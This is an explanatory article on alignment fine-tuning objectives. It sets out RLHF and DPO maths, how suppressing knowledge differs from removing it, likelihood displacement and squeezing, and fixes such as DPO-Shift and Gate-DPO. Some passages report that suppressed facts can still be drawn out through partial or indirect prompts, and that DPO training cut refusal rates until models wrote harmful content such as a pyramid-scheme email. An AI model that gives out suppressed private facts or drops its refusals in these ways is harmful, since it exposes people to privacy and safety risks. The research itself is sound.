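# Preservation versus suppression of knowledge in alignment fine-tuning objectives

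## What do preservation and suppression mean, and what does a standard preference loss ask for?

In alignment fine-tuning, developers change which answers a language model gives after it has been trained on a large body of text. They usually make answers that people prefer more likely and answers that people reject less likely. They intend the change to be narrow. For example, a model that stops giving recipes for poisons should still be able to explain chemistry. How far the usual training objectives achieve this depends partly on what they reward and partly on what happens inside the model during training.

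Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y. A chatbot samples its reply from this distribution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, and the same parameters determine the probabilities for every prompt.

### Knowing a fact and stating it

What a model knows and what it says can differ, and sometimes they should. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A useful model needs information about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. In this literature, "knowing" a fact is shorthand for having parameters that carry information from which some prompt, or some further processing, can produce the fact.

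Suppose a novelist's home address appeared in a model's training text. Before alignment fine-tuning, the model sometimes gives the address when a user asks about her, and afterwards it does not. Fine-tuning may have removed the address from the parameters, so that the model would have to learn it again. The parameters may instead still hold the address, while the model gives it almost no probability however the user asks. A third possibility is that the model withholds the address for the wordings that fine-tuning covered but gives it out for others. A tester cannot distinguish these cases by repeating the original question.

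A model can withhold a fact under one wording of a question and reveal it under another. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for making models forget, describes an experiment on models trained to forget facts about fictitious authors. Such a model usually invented a wrong answer when given the full question, but could still produce the right one when given only part of it. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a model that no longer recalls a fact directly can also often reach it by reasoning over related facts. In the novelist's case, the model might retain both the fact that she lives above a certain bakery and the bakery's location.

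Three terms keep these cases apart:

- **Suppression** means lowering the probability that a model shows a behaviour or states a fact, whether or not the underlying knowledge remains.
- **Removal** means the loss of the internal information that supports the behaviour or fact, so that the model would have to learn it again.
- **Preservation** means keeping the knowledge and abilities that the training was not meant to change.

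Usage varies between authors. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, reserve "removal" for eliminating the influence of particular training data, which in practice means retraining without that data. They point out that even this guarantees little about outputs. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still produce something very like him, because it generalises from its other training data.

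Suppression and preservation are easy to state formally. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) sets out the aim as a pair of conditions on the changed model M′:

$$\Pr[\,y \in Y(k) \mid x;\, M'\,] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad C(M') \approx C(M)$$

Here k is the piece of knowledge, Y(k) is the set of answers that reveal it, ε is a small tolerance, and C measures the model's overall capability apart from that knowledge. The condition on the left must hold for every query x, so a model that withholds the novelist's address only for some wordings fails it. A model that always withholds the address passes, whether or not it still has the knowledge. The conditions therefore define suppression with preservation, but leave open whether the knowledge has been removed. Ren and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring the changed model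 to come as close as possible to one retrained without the unwanted data. But their formula also compares the two models' output distributions, and models with the same outputs can differ internally.

Removal is also a matter of degree. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, describes a level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, where the internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but not gone. It places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level, suppression. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a structural reason why a method can stop there. It divides a model into a backbone, which turns text into internal representations, and a decoder, which turns those representations into output probabilities. If the decoder becomes insensitive to a fact, very little of the fact shows in the outputs, but the amount encoded in the representations depends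 only on the backbone. This argument is about what is possible, and it leaves open how much any particular training run changes the backbone.

Whether a developer needs to remove knowledge or only suppress it depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, whereas suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge.

Some researchers go further and hold that alignment hardly changes a model's knowledge. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and alignment only teaches it which style of answer to use. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, thinks this is wrong as a general account. A few thousand examples can change a model's style a good deal, but reinforcement learning on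 mathematics problems also raises scores across a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of style. So we can't rely on the hypothesis to guarantee that fine-tuning leaves abilities unchanged.

### The RLHF objective

Alignment commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given answers. With θ standing for the parameters, the loss is

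$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The SFT loss falls as the model gives the example answers more probability. Lambert notes that this is the same loss as in pretraining, applied only to the answer tokens, not the prompt. SFT includes no examples of what to avoid, so an unwanted answer loses probability only because other answers gain it and probabilities must add up to one.

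In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such comparisons to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It is usually assumed, following the Bradley–Terry model, that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

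The language model then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The expression on the left is the expected reward, over prompts from a dataset D and answers that the model itself generates. The distribution π_ref belongs to the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the new distribution lies from the reference:

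$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets how much this drift counts against reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the penalty for moving away from the reference, so a large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it move further to increase reward.

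All the preservation in this objective comes from the KL term. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this term, the best distribution puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie, and the model loses its variety. They stress that a perfect reward model would not help, because keeping a second-best answer available does not raise expected reward.

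The older standard algorithm for optimizing the objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, usually with a KL penalty in the loss. Both methods are on-policy, meaning they train on answers sampled from the current model, or a very recent version of it, rather than on a fixed dataset.

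### The ideal solution

The objective has an exact solution if one ignores how a neural network stores its probabilities. Fix a prompt and suppose that the probability of each answer can take any value, as long as the values are not negative and add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation. Writing the KL divergence out as a sum and dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

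Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the bracket is the logarithm of π(y | x) divided by π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), repairs this and gives a proper distribution π\*. The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Nothing in log Z(x) depends on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. The solution is therefore

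$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the optimal distribution, each answer's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and adds that the objective is strictly concave when β > 0, so the optimum is unique.

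The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that research on fine-tuning largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same interpretation and calls it a generalised Bayes update, because the reward replaces a true likelihood. The comparison is useful for understanding suppression, since finite evidence never reduces a nonzero probability to exactly zero.

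Suppose a user asks about the novelist, and the reference model has only three possible answers: a list of her novels, a list of her prizes, and her home address. The address has a reward of −3, and the other two answers each have a reward of 0.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Ideal, β = 3 | Ideal, β = 1 | Ideal, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 0.5 | 0 | 0.572 | 0.617 | 0.625 |
| Prizes | 0.3 | 0 | 0.343 | 0.370 | 0.375 |
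| Address | 0.2 | −3 | 0.084 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |

With β = 1, the factor for the address is exp(−3), about 0.05, which reduces 0.2 to about 0.01. The factor for the other answers is exp(0) = 1. The three products add up to about 0.81, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.617 for novels, 0.370 for prizes and 0.012 for the address. The odds of novels to prizes are still 5 to 3. The address has lost 94% of its probability, but a model with these probabilities would still give it about once in eighty replies.

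The optimum stops at 0.012 because deleting the address altogether would raise the expected reward by another 0.037 but the KL divergence by 0.049, and at β = 1 the added penalty would outweigh the added reward. A smaller β moves the optimum closer to zero without ever reaching it.

On paper, then, the objective suppresses selectively. For any two answers a and b, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

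so answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds exactly. The selectivity is only as good as the reward, though. If the people who compare answers happen to like hearing about prizes, and that answer earns a reward of 1, then at β = 1 the odds of novels to prizes go from 5:3 to about 5:8. Nobody set out to change how often the model lists her novels.

The objective also suppresses knowledge without requiring its removal. Suppose a small program draws answers from the unmodified reference model. It passes on novels and prizes every time, but it passes on the address with probability exp(−3), about one time in twenty, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The replies that reach the user follow the ideal distribution exactly, though no parameter has changed. Korbak and colleagues make the general point that filtering a model's outputs and fine-tuning the model are two ways of approximating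 the same target. They also discuss a stricter target for absolute rules, such as never producing a curse word, which multiplies the probability of forbidden texts by zero. That would reduce the address's probability to zero, but a filter could do the same while the model behind it still held the address. Training may destroy information on its way to the target, but the objective does not reward this.

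### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model and, in its standard form, without sampling from the model during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the ideal solution and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In practice nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from pairs of answers:

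$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The dataset D contains prompts x, each with a preferred answer y_w (the winner) and a rejected answer y_l (the loser). The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is again the frozen reference model. Δ_w and Δ_l are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers since training began, and β converts these changes into units of reward. The function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into the probability that a person would choose y_w, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

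Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight scales both changes. It is one half at the start of training, close to one when the model has the pair in the wrong order, and close to zero once the model favors the preferred answer by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

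In the novelist example, the loss and the ideal solution agree. If the list of novels is the preferred answer and the address is the rejected one, moving from the reference to the ideal distribution at β = 1 raises the log probability of the novels by 0.21 and lowers that of the address by 2.79. The difference between these changes is 3, which equals the difference in reward. But the loss depends only on this difference, so it can improve while both answers become less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

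β does not always set the stopping point either. A reward gap of 3 corresponds to people choosing the novels over the address about 95% of the time. If every comparison in the dataset goes against the address, no finite gap minimises the loss, and it keeps falling as the address's probability approaches zero. Lambert mentions variants of DPO that counter this kind of overfitting by assuming some noise in the preference labels.

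### Why real training departs from the ideal

The derivation assumed that the probability of every answer to every prompt could be set freely. In a real model, the same parameters produce the list of novels, the prizes and the address, along with every answer about every other novelist, so a step that lowers the probability of one answer also disturbs the rest. Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no parameter setting that represents the ideal distribution. Even if one exists, the training algorithm has to find it, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* points out that many practical methods, including PPO and GRPO, optimise approximations of the exact objective.

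The training data are also limited. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the standard for RLHF, used 31,000 prompts in its reinforcement learning stage, according to Lambert. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build alignment data, observes that alignment operates only on sampled responses. The KL penalty has the same limit, because training computes it only on the training prompts. If no prompt concerns organic chemistry, neither the reward nor the penalty applies to the model's answers about it, and training can change those answers only through parameters they share with other topics.

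Even on the training prompts, the KL penalty gives rare answers little protection. It averages over the new model's outputs, so an answer the new model has stopped giving adds almost nothing to the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a correct but unusual answer 1% of the time. Dropping that answer completely and scaling up the others produces a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If the reward model wrongly scores the answer more than about one point below the others, then at β = 1 the training objective is higher when the answer is dropped than when it stays at 1%.

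Shared parameters are useful as well as troublesome, because they can extend suppression to questions that aren't in the dataset. If the model had a separate table of probabilities for each prompt, training on one question about the novelist would not affect any paraphrase of it. But sharing parameters also means that training can change knowledge that nobody meant to change. Researchers call the resulting loss of general ability the alignment tax, or the safety tax when the training is for safety. OpenAI encountered it with InstructGPT, whose scores fell on public language benchmarks, and responded by mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the reinforcement learning.

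## Why can lowering a rejected answer also lower answers the model should keep?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap Δ_w − Δ_l, so it can be the same whether the preferred answer becomes more likely or less likely. Suppose the preferred answer is a paragraph about the novelist's books, the rejected answer is a sentence giving her address, and β = 0.1. If training raises the log-probability of the paragraph by 2 and lowers that of the address sentence by 3, the gap is 5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.474. If training instead lowers the two log-probabilities by 4 and 9, the gap and the loss are the same, but the model is now about 55 times less likely to write the paragraph than the reference model was.

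Several groups had already noticed this effect in DPO training when *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the harm depends on which ones. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the probability goes to another good paragraph about the novelist's books, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers. They point out that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, where few answers are correct. Their example is the drop in mathematics and reasoning scores that earlier studies found after DPO.

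### How a push on two answers moves a third

To choose its next token, a language model turns the text so far into a hidden state h, a list of numbers. Each token z in the vocabulary has an output vector W_z, and its score is the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores.

Suppose both answers are single tokens. The gap between their scores grows fastest when h moves in the direction W_w − W_l. Moving h by s(W_w − W_l) changes the score of every token z by s⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩, including tokens that appear in neither answer.

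In an example with three tokens, the preferred token has the output vector (1, 1), the rejected token has (1, 0) and a third token has (0, 2). Their starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's is (0, 1). Moving one unit in that direction adds 1 to the preferred token's score, 0 to the rejected token's and 2 to the third token's.

| Distance moved | Preferred | Rejected | Third |
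|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

The DPO loss improves at every step because the odds of the preferred token over the rejected one rise from 2:1 to 40:1. The preferred token's probability rises slightly at first. But a token's probability grows only while its score rises faster than the average rise across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Once the third token is likely enough, that average exceeds the rise in the preferred token's score, and the preferred token's probability falls.

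The preferred token's score rises by ‖W_w‖² − ⟨W_w, W_l⟩ per unit of s, so it rises less when the token's vector is more like the rejected token's. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels what they have in common. "No" and "Never" both express denial, so the difference between their vectors may point towards words unrelated to denial. Razin and colleagues split the difference vector into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The second part was longer for every model and pair they measured. For "No" minus "Never" in Gemma-2B, the first part had length 0.16 and the second 3.14.

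The theory treats hidden states and output vectors as free parameters, so it leaves out the network that computes the hidden states. It also describes only the direction of change at a given moment, so it doesn't show where training ends.

### Two experiments on displacement

In the simplest experiment, models accepted or rejected statements in one word. After a short round of SFT, Razin and colleagues trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt and one pair of words. They repeated this with ten prompts per pair and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

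| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |

With one prompt and one-word answers, displacement can't be due to conflicts between training examples or to answer length, both of which earlier work had suggested as causes. The last row is benign because the probability went to other spellings of "yes".

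The figures give the largest fall between any two steps, and the worst stage can pass quickly. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No", the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 0.40 after five steps. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to " no" (lowercase, with a leading space), which means the same as "No". The harm in that run therefore depended heavily on when training stopped.

The second experiment is closer to real alignment work. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. The prompts were 450 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test set. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label.

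After one pass of DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. In one example, Llama gave two short refusals to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme before training, but wrote the email afterward.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair teaches the model to prefer one wording of a refusal to another, and lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered that of the preferred one. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which training remained stable, so a lower rate might do less damage. They don't claim that DPO generally has this effect, and they note that developers have used it successfully in many models.

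### Measuring similarity in longer answers

For answers of many tokens, the hidden states matter as well as the output vectors. Let S_w be the sum of the model's hidden states just before each token of the preferred answer, and S_l the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

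The score is high when the rejected answer's sum extends further in the direction of S_w than S_w itself does. The theory predicts more displacement for pairs with higher scores. This prediction relies on the simplifying assumption that some coefficients equal one, although they were positive only about 69% of the time.

To test the CHES score, researchers ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by score and trained separate models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. On UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, sets of pairs with higher scores always produced more displacement. Training on the highest-scoring pairs severely lowered the preferred answers' log-probability, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and a comparison of only the final hidden states,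 failed to identify the harmful pairs.

CHES also tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer. Hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to ⟨S_w, S_l⟩. Length-normalised CHES removes this bias by averaging the hidden states instead of summing them.

Training pairs for other prompts can further reduce the probability of an answer the model should keep. Suppose one prompt asks about the novelist, with a list of her books as the preferred answer, and another asks about a poet, with a list of prizes preferred to an address. The two pairs do not conflict, but if the prompts have similar hidden states, the second pair also makes a list of prizes more likely for the novelist, which can make the list of books less likely. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for single-token answers.

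### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start from a different question: how does one training step on an input x_u change the model's predictions for another input x_o? For a small learning rate η, they split the change into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

The loss determines G, the direction and strength of the push. K measures how strongly the shared parameters connect the two inputs, and A depends on the model's current predictions for x_o. In a model that classifies handwritten digits, training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for a similar-looking image of a 9.

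For a rejected answer, G points the opposite way from SFT. Because of the softmax function, a gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability raises each other token's score in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table below shows the result of one such step, of size 1 in the scores, for four possible tokens.

| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
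|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Token D had a probability of only 0.01, yet pushing it down raised A's probability by 0.10. Nearly all of that increase came from B and C, which did not appear in the training data. Pushing down the most likely token does not cause this harm, and in this example it raises the probabilities of the other three tokens.

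Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the model's distribution has a sharp peak and the rejected answer is already unlikely. Both conditions are common in DPO with a fixed dataset, where people or other models wrote the answers. In their DPO runs, none of the kinds of answer they tracked became more likely. They conclude that the probability went to whatever output was already most likely, and suggest this may be why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

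However, squeezing cannot be the whole explanation of likelihood displacement. When two single-token answers share a prompt, raising the preferred token's probability lowers the other tokens' scores in proportion to their probabilities, and lowering the rejected token's probability raises them by the same amounts. These side effects cancel, so the preferred token's score rises, the rejected token's score falls and the other scores stay the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token can never lose probability if training changes only the output vectors and the hidden state stays fixed. In the three-token case above, the preferred token lost probability because the hidden state changed.

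The two pushes also can cancel only when they act on the same distribution. Once two longer answers diverge, the rejected answer's later tokens follow text that isn't in the preferred answer, so no upward push offsets the squeezing there. Losses that use only unwanted answers, such as NPO, have no upward push from a preferred answer.

The accounts differ on which data are risky. By Ren and Sutherland's reasoning, answers sampled from the model itself should be safer, because the model already gives them a fair probability. But in the refusal experiment the model had written both answers, and refusals still fell sharply. Razin and colleagues also trained the same models on pairs that people had labelled, each with one refusal and one harmful answer from a mixture of other models. The preferred answers became more likely, and refusals did not fall. In this setting, the similarity of the answers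 therefore seems to have mattered more than their source, although the Llama and Gemma runs with labelled pairs also used one-fifth of the learning rate.

Reinforcement learning can squeeze probabilities too. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same proportional rule for penalised tokens and argues that this rule leaves too little probability for valid but less common lines of reasoning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update.

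### Adding an SFT term

The most direct repair adds a reward for keeping the preferred answer likely:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{pref}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) and regularized preference optimization (RPO) both have this form, with different preference losses. The added term is the SFT loss on the preferred answers, weighted by λ. In the opening example, two very different outcomes had the same DPO loss. With a λ of 0.1, the combined loss is 0.6 lower for the outcome that raises the paragraph's probability.

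DPO-Positive (DPOP) applies a penalty only when the preferred answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPOP}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda\max(0, -\Delta_w))\big)\right]$$

With λ = 1, the loss stays at 0.474 for the good outcome but rises to 0.644 for the bad one. Displacement is still possible with the penalty. If the address falls by 13 instead of 9, the loss returns to 0.474 even though the paragraph is still 55 times less likely than before.

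Razin and colleagues show that the general SFT term always adds an upward push of size λ‖∇ log π_θ(y_w | x)‖² on the preferred answer. The answer becomes more likely only if this push outweighs any downward push from the preference loss. The term protects the text of the preferred answer, including its faults, but doesn't directly protect other good answers. Developers also have to tune λ, whose best value in the refusal experiment was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

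### Weakening the rejected term

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, leave the preferred answer alone and reduce the push against the rejected one:

$$L_{\mathrm{Shift}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - f(\lambda)\,\Delta_l)\big)\right], \qquad 0 < f(\lambda) < 1$$

The factor f(λ), which weakens the push against the rejected answer, can stay fixed or change during training. If the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities point in similar directions, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the preferred one's. One step with the weaker push then leaves the preferred answer more likely than one step of DPO from the same starting point. This was the case for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs with a Llama-3-8B model. For most of the other pairs, the weaker push leaves the preferred answer less likely than DPO does.

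Lowering f(λ) also narrows the gap between the answers. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping it close to 1, which limits both the loss of separation and the protection against displacement. In the opening example, the losses for the good and bad outcomes are nearly equal at f(λ) = 0.95 (0.480 and 0.491) but further apart at f(λ) = 0.5 (0.533 and 0.668). In the team's experiments on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the method largely reduced displacement and could beat DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers.

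The push against rejected answers may also help the model generalise. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's push towards chosen answers from its push against rejected ones, and finds that the latter shapes the model's behaviour late in training on prompts unlike the training data. It suggests that this may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. If so, weakening the push against rejected answers could make suppression less reliable on new wordings.

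### Removing near-identical pairs

Some pairs in preference datasets have identical or nearly identical answers. Yang and colleagues found one in UltraFeedback whose preferred and rejected answers were both "Female." An exact duplicate is harmless in standard DPO because raising the preferred answer and lowering the rejected one cancel out. The risk comes from near-duplicates, such as another pair in which both answers say, in slightly different words, that Dan got a coke out of the cooler.

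In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Both this filter and the added SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but the filter raised refusal rates more. The log-probabilities of the preferred answers in the training data tell a different story:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
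| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The method that refused more often had made its preferred refusals less likely. This is probably because a refusal can take many forms, and the filter changed what the model learned from the pairs. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low scores, so the filter kept them, and the remaining data mostly contrasted refusing with complying. A particular refusal could then become less likely as other refusals became more likely. The SFT term protected the particular refusal but left in place all the pairs that pushed against some other refusal. Supporting this explanation, Razin and colleagues found that training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the pairs.

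The filtered set had fewer than twenty of the about 370 training pairs. One pass over so few examples is very little training, which may explain some of the benefit. A run on an equally small random sample would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of training so briefly. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

Filtering can also remove the most informative data. To teach a model to leave out the novelist's address and change nothing else, a developer might pair a paragraph about her with the same paragraph plus the address. The pair isolates the unwanted fact because the two answers differ only in the address, but a similarity filter would probably discard the pair because the answers are so alike.

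*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) handles such ambiguous pairs differently. Its method searches for small parameter changes that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, so a change that makes both less likely does not count as progress.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compares several fixes on the same model, Pythia-410M, a small model from 2023, and the same 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model, and in the gap between preferred and rejected answers.

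| Method | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | 8.9 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 | 14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |

Ren and Sutherland's remedy, extended SFT, changes the model before preference training begins, whereas an SFT term in the loss acts during it. IPO replaces the DPO loss with (Δ_w − Δ_l − 1/(2τ))², which is smallest when the gap Δ_w − Δ_l equals 1/(2τ), so pushing the answers further apart raises the loss. Cal-DPO also keeps the implied rewards near fixed targets.

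Gate-DPO, which Mouiche and Bahi propose, multiplies Δ_l by a gate that closes as the rejected answer becomes unlikely:

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. With their settings of α = 50 and τ = 0.10, the gate is about 0.92 when s is 0.15 and about 0.08 when s is 0.05. The gate therefore weakens the downward push on the rejected answer when its tokens are already improbable, which is where squeezing does the most damage.

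DPO and DPO-Shift produced the widest gaps but also the largest drops among unrelated answers, so a wide gap is weak evidence that training preserved what it should. The result for DPO-Shift is much worse than Yang and colleagues reported. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models differ and a DPO-Shift factor close to 1 leaves the training loss nearly the same as DPO's.

The size of the problem varied greatly between models. On the same data, standard DPO lowered the preferred answers' log-probability by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. Gate-DPO raised it in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. Their evidence about answer quality is limited, however. AI judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts. Their study also doesn't compare Gate-DPO with CHES filtering or the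 added SFT term. Its largest models have seven billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so it provides little evidence about the models that companies deploy now.

Three other proposals from 2026 change different parts of training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance from the reference model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* changes the optimiser, on the theory that the push against rejected answers grows fastest where the loss curves most sharply. *ACPO* adjusts the strength of the rejected-answer term during training for models that handle both images and text.

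## Can a loss built only from unwanted answers remove one piece of knowledge?

DPO needs a better answer to set against each rejected one. A developer who wants a model to lose the novelist's address may have only the address. Methods for machine unlearning start from a *forget set* of prompts and answers that the model should no longer know, and usually a *retain set* of material that it should keep. They minimise a sum of two terms:

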